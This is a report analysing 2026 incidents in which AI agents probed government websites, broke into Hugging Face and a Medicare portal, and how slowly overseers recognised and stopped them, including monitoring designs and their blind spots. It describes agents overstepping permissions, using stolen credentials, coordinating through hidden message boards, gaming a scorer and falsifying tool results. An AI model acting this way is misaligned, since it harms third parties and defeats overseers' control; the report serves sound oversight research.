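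Most of the activity looked like agents fetching data to answer research questions. In three cases, after ordinary requests had failed, the agents tested the data provider's website for security weaknesses, though none of their instructions appeared to concern security. A week later, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, described two more cases, which they found partly in the records of a Portuguese web archive. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* gives counts for two of the first three cases.

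| Dates (2026) | Website | What the agents wanted | Hostile probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–26 May | University of New Mexico digital library | A photograph | 7 |
| 28 May | Data USA | Education data | 12 |
| 28 May and 9 June | Library and Archives Canada | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | 13 of 899 requests |
| 17 June | US Department of Education | School statistics | At least 1 in over 200,000 requests |
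| 20–21 June | Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Data on medicines | A low number |

Cable and colleagues found no sign that these hostile probes had succeeded, but they couldn't rule out other attempts that left no public record. They linked the activity at Data USA and the Australian institute to a group of agents that OpenAI had confirmed as its own, because the targets, methods and timing matched. They were not confident that the agents at the Canadian archive came from OpenAI.

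The behaviour may not be limited to one company's models. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists a volunteer's report from October that models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get around website restrictions while taking public benchmarks. It has not been established that any of them succeeded.

The hostile probes were a small share of all requests. They made up 1.4 per cent of requests at the Canadian archive. At the Department of Education, there was one clear attempt among more than 200,000 requests, so a reviewer who read a thousand requests at random would have had about a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing it. We don't know how often agents behave this way per task, because the public records don't show how many tasks they finished without a hostile probe.

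The outside researchers recognised the pattern three to four months after the events. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that an automatic firewall had blocked the agents' first attempts at the Australian institute. But a firewall can reject a request without anyone working out what sent it or why. Cable and colleagues told the Department of Education about the probe on 25 September, and the department replied that it had observed no impact on its services.

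Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security told Help Net Security that in the Australian incidents "the operator didn't notice for weeks, and the target didn't notice at all". Those incidents also included an intrusion into a Medicare statistics portal, which OpenAI disclosed only in September.

These cases make unpermitted calls weaker evidence of harmful aims. An agent that wanted a photograph made the same kind of call that an attacker would. If ordinary agents make such calls even occasionally, the likelihood ratio of 100 in the payroll example is too high for agents that often meet obstacles in their work. But an overseer may not need to know the aim. Testing a stranger's website for weaknesses is unacceptable whether the agent wants a photograph or intends harm, and a rule against it would have stopped the agent in either case.

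An agent's operator can also recognise trials more easily than the website's staff can, because the operator can see the task, the failed requests and how the agent then changed its behaviour. The staff see a few strange requests among thousands and may never learn that an agent sent them. OpenAI was therefore much better placed than the University of New Mexico to recognise the seven probes.

### What overseers have on their side

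Complete logs make a large difference to what overseers can see. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, using models with their safety filters switched off. Willison (2026), a software developer who follows such incidents, quotes the institute's finding that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times. According to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, ten of the 122 attempts involved such action. The institute could count these cases because it had run the tests itself and could review every attempt. Agents doing office work with working filters would presumably take such action much less often.

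In that case, the institute's security team first noticed unusual outgoing data transfers during the tests. Volume also exposed OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. ThePrint's *OpenAI’s rogue agents are really terrible burglars* (2026) reports that Hugging Face noticed a surge of more than 17,000 actions and queries. Monitors detect a surge much more easily than a few strange calls, so volume helps overseers when an agent explores clumsily or many agents work at once, but helps little when one agent needs ten calls.

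Overseers can also combine evidence across sessions if they know that the same agent, account or customer was behind them. In the sequential test, a ten-call learning phase provides about 1.5 units of evidence on average, far below the 6.9 needed for an alarm. Five such phases provide about 7.7, which makes an alarm likely even though no single session would have caused one. Ordinary sessions lower the total on average, so combining sessions does not by itself cause more false alarms.

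After a report in September that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on a German-language wiki, outside investigators searched other websites for the same strings of data, usernames and messages. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, identified 18 more sites this way, according to The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known*.

Some of this work is easy to automate. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for recurring names and phrases. Within hours of the original report, he was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. But he started from a known case, and an overseer looking for the first case would have no such data to work from.

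Comparing requests also helped Cable and colleagues work out what the agents at the Department of Education were doing, which no single request would have revealed. More than 10,000 requests carried a similar label, and 99.6 per cent of those used settings that matched one public benchmark question about school counsellors and bullying.

Automated triage could filter out many of the false alarms. Suppose a second monitor reads the whole session behind each of the 1,010 daily alarms, dismisses 99 per cent of the false ones and keeps 90 per cent of the real ones. About ten false alarms and nine real ones would remain, and a small team could review them all. For this to work, the second monitor must use evidence that the first one didn't, such as the agent's instructions or its written reasoning. If both use only the pattern of calls, a burst of innocent retries may trigger both.

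An agent's written reasoning is the most direct evidence of its purpose. If an agent writes "I'll check whether a closed record can be reopened before I close the real one", an overseer can dismiss the alarm in seconds. The reasoning might equally reveal a purpose that nobody would have guessed from the agent's tool calls. Studying it closely can take time, though. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of the research organisation's staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, trying to understand how the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved and reasoned.

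Without an agent's reasoning, even careful experts may be unable to tell what its actions were for. In the 40 seconds before the hostile probe at the Department of Education, the agents sent a series of requests with odd values. Cable and colleagues could list every request in order, but they write that the purpose is "unclear" without more context and the agents' reasoning.

Overseers often won't have that reasoning. Baumann and colleagues had complete records of tool calls, but they had reasoning from only about 6,600 of their nearly 18,000 sessions. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. For agents like these, a second monitor would have to rely more on the task, the permissions and comparisons with other sessions.

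## Whether recorded signs led to a timely response

Several incidents in 2026 left detailed records of what agents did, when people noticed and what they then decided. The dates in these records provide a test of the argument's last two steps, recognition and timely response.

Overseers' failures in these incidents are more informative about tool learning than their successes. The agents entered systems they had no permission to use, which is far easier to recognise as a problem than an agent learning the tools of its job. Overseers who miss a break-in will probably miss that learning too. But a monitor that detects an agent crossing a boundary may detect nothing when another agent learns its tools without crossing one.

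### From the first message to the attribution

The best-documented incident is the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. The agents worked in closed environments without internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do.

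The first signs had appeared two months earlier, in training, when agents were given tasks they couldn't finish because they couldn't access a file. OpenAI's August technical report gives the following sequence.

| Date (2026) | What the records held | Who noticed at the time | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving each other messages; one used a stranger's Hugging Face credentials to look for a file | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
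| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team, at about this time | OpenAI reports no action |
| 26–27 June | Agents took control of an internal server, and activity spread across the internal network | A monitoring tool, then staff on call | Traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent traffic put the server out of action | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
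| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, and agents reached the internet again | Nobody, as far as OpenAI reports | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Removed the intruders |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity on OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool, then incident responders | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

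METR and Redwood Research examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, and their dates for the takeover of the server, the outage, the restart and the intrusion agree with OpenAI's. They didn't examine the activity in May or OpenAI's response, so most of the dates for those events come from OpenAI's account. An outside researcher has since found independent evidence of the activity on 13 May.

The delays follow from the dates, and for some events OpenAI also gives the time of day.

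| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | Internal team's notice, about 26 May | 14 days |
| Internal team's notice | Start of the intrusion, 11 July | 46 days |
| Alert of 27 June | Start of the intrusion | 14 days |
| Server taken offline, 5 July | Start of the intrusion | 6 days |
| Start of the intrusion, 11 July, 04:38 | OpenAI's next alert, 19 July, 12:03 | 8 days 7 hours |
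| Start of the intrusion | OpenAI's attribution, 20 July | 9 days |
| Alert of 19 July, 12:03 | Responders begin stopping runs, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes |

Even during the last of these delays, which lasted five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems and created an administrator account. One of them also completed the challenge OpenAI had set it, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

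Warning time is the interval between recognition and effective action, and whether OpenAI had any depends on what counts as recognition. If the learning period ran from the first message on 12 May to the intrusion on 11 July, it lasted 60 days. If the team that saw unauthorised internet access in late May recognised what it was seeing, recognition came 14 days after the first message and left 46 days of warning. If recognition means understanding that agents were working together to break into other people's systems, it came on 20 July, 69 days after the first message and nine days after the intrusion, so OpenAI had no warning time.

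It is also debatable whether this was one learning period. The agents that attacked in July were new runs, and METR reports that OpenAI's move to a fresh server on 6 July erased the earlier messages. But the research model behind most of the attack had trained during the weeks when the messages and internet access were available, so its weights may reflect some of that experience.

A stricter count would begin with the restart. The first runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, roughly 80 hours before the intrusion. That is a long time for a monitor, though short for a committee. If anyone had raised the alarm, a response as fast as the one on 19 July would have taken only a small fraction of it.

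### What the agents wanted to find out

The attack on Hugging Face was partly an attempt to learn an interface. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent submits a secret string, called a flag, as proof that its attack worked, and an automated scorer marks the attempt. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked.

OpenAI's simpler explanation is that the agents were looking for solutions to cheat with. METR's explanation accounts for more of what the agents did. Many were already confident that their task was impossible, so they had little hope of finding a legitimate solution to copy. They often had good reason to think so. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

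The scorer was a difficult part of the interface to learn by trial because an agent submits its answer at the end of its run. According to METR, some agents, usually those with little of their budget left, risked failing their own tasks to test something for the others. One agent's trial could therefore spare another the same trial, and an overseer who followed a single run would have seen only a fraction of the learning.

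About 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had sent 1,188 messages.

Within hours, the agents had a general way of producing the correct flags, but they believed the scorer would check the record of their work and reject any flag obtained improperly. OpenAI hadn't used such a check, and METR believes the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. If the agents had understood how the scorer worked, they might not have attacked Hugging Face.

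The trials left plenty of traces. Agents discussed their plans openly in their written reasoning, and those that wanted to mislead someone had the scorer in mind, not human reviewers. The records had one serious flaw. METR found falsified tool results in about 7 per cent of the runs it examined, though every case was a small and obvious test. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different sets of records.

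OpenAI had also recorded some of this learning during training, but it measured the trend only when it reviewed old training runs after the attack. The review found that the research model had increasingly probed systems outside its tasks, particularly when the proper tools were missing or broken. Some of these attempts succeeded and earned a reward, which made further attempts more likely.

### Why the alerts in June and July changed so little

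The staff who answered the alert on 27 June had traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were exchanging messages and using the internal server to reach other systems. They nevertheless advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI hasn't published its reasons. One likely explanation is that the agents were taking a hacking test, so signs of hacking looked normal. This is a base-rate problem, because the behaviour that should have raised an alarm was close to the behaviour OpenAI had asked for. The agents were supposed to attack the program in their task, but they were exploring the company's own network.

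The response on 5 July was faster and more thorough. OpenAI took the server offline the same day, removed the agents' shared credentials, reported the flaw to the software's maker and resumed its hacking tests two days later. Agents reached the internet again within hours. The people in charge had treated the event as a weakness in the server to repair and had not dealt with the agents, which would look for another.

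OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood even the July attack primarily as a security issue. It later saw that the models had turned to unacceptable strategies because their tasks were hard. A team that finds a model misbehaving may have to stop the model everywhere, rather than just close a flaw as a security team would.

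What staff found also did not reach the people with the authority to act on it. OpenAI says that staff on call found the agents' message board on 27 June, but that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents were not aware of it or what it meant.

Workload may have slowed the response. A Reuters report from July, published in The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, cites four people familiar with OpenAI's practices who said its tests produced so much data that employees could not always keep up. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them.

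In the later investigation, METR and Redwood spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits on having AI agents read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They write that they could not have done the work in the time available without the agents, but that the agents made errors which went unnoticed for some time. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They saw no sign that it had lied about what it read, but could not rule this out.

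### How Hugging Face found the intruders

Hugging Face recognised the attack sooner than OpenAI did, although it had less information and could not see the agents' tasks or reasoning. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a language model sorted the company's security signals to separate real threats from daily noise, and that several signals together revealed the intrusion.

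Hugging Face published its disclosure on Thursday 16 July and said only that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. METR reports that the company locked the agents out on the 13th. The delay was therefore probably about two days, over a weekend. That was long enough for the agents to do most of what they did, since OpenAI says they needed less than 13 hours to get from running commands on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day.

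To understand the attack, Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyse its log of the agents' actions. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and within hours finished an analysis that it says would normally take days. Hugging Face still did not know whose agents they were or which model powered them.

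Something other than recognition of the attack may have ended most of it. METR found that a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the others, stopped at the same moment, at around 01:30 on 12 July. It thinks an outside process ended their runs but doesn't know what that process was. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

OpenAI learned of the intrusion from Hugging Face's public disclosure and did not at first connect it with its own tests. OpenAI says it wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. Reuters' sources put the first contact between the companies on or around 20 July, perhaps meaning the first conversation about OpenAI's agents.

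OpenAI took about nine days to recognize the incident and Hugging Face took about two, although only OpenAI had the complete logs, which should make recognition easier. The logs were useful on 20 July, when OpenAI could match stolen credentials in its own files with those Hugging Face had already replaced. Before that, nobody at OpenAI had a reason to search the logs for Hugging Face.

### Whether the activity in May was a warning

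Outside researchers think OpenAI missed an obvious chance. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, the independent researcher who had traced the agents' messages across other websites, found signs that the agents had been more active on 13 May than OpenAI had described. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports his evidence that agents had taken over two accounts at Hugging Face and used them to send oddly formatted files to its servers. He and others who reviewed the evidence thought this looked like an attempt to map or test the network, though nothing suggests it led to a break-in.

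Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the behaviour in May a "clear warning sign" that could have helped prevent the July attack. Wiedermann-Möller agreed that catching it then might have prevented what followed. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event.

OpenAI's own judgement is more guarded. It writes that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Press accounts have tended to state this more strongly. The Reuters article says the signals "should have" triggered a response, and the headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* replaces an earlier response with prevention. An earlier response might have failed, as the one on 5 July did.

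Judging whether the response was timely takes more hindsight for some dates than for others. In mid-May, an agent used someone else's credentials to look for a missing file. OpenAI says that models under training often cheat, mostly by finding answers on public websites or in a program's version history, so the first cases may have been hard to pick out from many milder ones. OpenAI hasn't said how many similar traces from the same weeks led to nothing. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how strong a warning the activity was at the time.

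By 26 May a team had seen agents accessing the internet without permission, and by 27 June staff had linked activity across the company's network to agents in a hacking test. A cautious overseer could have stopped the run without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were already doing something OpenAI had tried to prevent and pausing a test does little harm. The outside researchers therefore have a much stronger case on the June decision.

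The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that reasonable monitoring would have caught the behaviour, including the kind OpenAI already applied to its customers' use of its models. OpenAI's tests partly support this. On a sample of the July runs, its customer-facing review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. OpenAI had not been using that system where it ran its least restricted agents.

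### Slow discoveries and prompt stops

The intrusion into the Australian Medicare statistics portal took longer to discover. OpenAI's agents gained access in June, OpenAI knew about it in August, and the Australian government heard in September. OpenAI therefore found out one to three months after the intrusion, and the government found out between a day and two months after OpenAI did.

The case has two separate delays, one in noticing the activity and one in reporting it, because OpenAI could read the agents' logs but did not own the portal. A third party that needs to check its own systems gets no help from a warning that only the operator sees. Hugging Face found its intruders itself, whereas the Australian officials depended on OpenAI to notice the activity and tell them.

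OpenAI has also reacted quickly. On 20 September, a research model in training reached the internet from an environment meant to have no access. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Neither article gives the time between the alert and the end of the run.

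In July, OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model from internal use for further testing after observing problems with its behaviour. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, welcomed the decision but thought it a bad sign that such a step counted as good news. He quotes an OpenAI employee who described the system as well loved and said that removing it had slowed the company's work. The case shows that OpenAI was willing to act, but the time between observing the problems and withdrawing the model is not public.

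| Case | First recorded sign to recognition | Recognition to response |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, seen by OpenAI | 14 to 69 days, depending on what counts as recognition | Under 6 hours on 19 July; no stop after the notice in May or the alert in June |
| Hugging Face attack, seen by Hugging Face | About 2 days | Agents locked out by 13 July |
| Medicare portal | 1 to 3 months | Government told up to 2 months later |
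| Research model in September | 15 minutes to an alert, 18 to human review | Not published |

The September case shows that the delays earlier in the year were not inherent in overseeing agents. At the same company, the delay fell from weeks to minutes in one summer. But the company had just been through a public crisis, and its staff were watching for this kind of event. Reaching the internet from a closed environment is also a clear signal that software can check for, whereas spending 18 minutes learning the commands of a records system is not.

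### Monitoring since October

OpenAI described its new monitoring on 29 October in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, summarises how it works. The system examines an agent's activity in four stages, each more expensive than the last:

1. Small classifiers look for worrying patterns in the model's internal calculations. OpenAI set them to catch as much as possible and accepts many false alarms at this stage.
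2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls.
3. An investigating agent reads the full history and can run code to reconstruct what happened.
4. For sensitive work, an automated investigation compares the history with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person.

Each stage uses evidence that the previous stage lacked, which should help to filter out false alarms. OpenAI is still studying whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so the system also passes a random 5 per cent of unflagged activity to the reviewing model. If it sampled each call separately, and an agent made ten calls that the classifiers didn't flag, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one was reviewed (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The reviewing model would still have to detect a problem in a single, probably ordinary call.

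When OpenAI replayed the July records through the new system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their closed environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The 30-hour figure suggests that OpenAI counted from the night of 9 July, when an agent got out of its test machine, rather than from when agents first reached the internet, some 76 hours before the break-in. Either way, the alert would have left ample time to stop the runs.

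The replay is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident, so it tested the monitors on the case they were built to catch. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation. It also reports that OpenAI admitted the monitors for this kind of behaviour were not running during the July tests, so the comparison is between the new system and having no such monitors.

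Changes to the response may matter as much. In its August report, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting something of concern. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it, whereas under the new rule uncertainty alone would have been a reason to pause.

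OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes further safeguards. EconoTimes reports that the system now automatically pauses a research model that reaches the internet. When someone orders a halt, a tool called Control Room can stop the model's output within 35 seconds. Output from the company's most capable research models also stops if Control Room fails.

If staff used all the time the August goals allow, about an hour would pass between detection and the end of the run. Nearly all of it would be spent on notification and judgement, so the 35 seconds add little. An automatic pause would remove this delay, but only for events that software can recognise without a person's judgement. Stopping an agent that stays within its permissions would still require a human decision, and the agent might learn its interface in less than an hour.

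### Incidents that nobody has found

All these delays come from incidents that someone discovered, which makes overseers look faster than they are. If ten incidents happened on 1 June, and overseers discovered five within a day and the other five after 200 days, someone who studied them on 1 September would know of only the first five. They would conclude that discovery takes a day at most, when the average across all ten is about 100 days.

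There is reason to think the missing group is not small. OpenAI acknowledged some of its agents' activity only after outsiders had published it. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's employees learned of one case, at the software repository RubyGems, because the Nightingale Collective had found it. Outsiders can search only public websites and archives, so they would not find agents that misbehaved on a company's private systems. A lawsuit that California filed in November alleges 80 incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but no court has tested that allegation.

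The record is also biased in the opposite direction. When a monitor stops an agent within minutes and no harm results, the company has little reason to publish the case and journalists have little to report. Prompt stops are therefore probably more common than the record shows, but nobody knows which of the two groups of unrecorded cases is larger.

Deliberate tests can show whether recorded signs lead to a timely response better than incidents can, because the tester knows how many signs there were to find. OpenAI agreed in November to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems. METR will assess the monitoring of the company's largest training run. Apollo Research will examine whether models could work covertly against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it.
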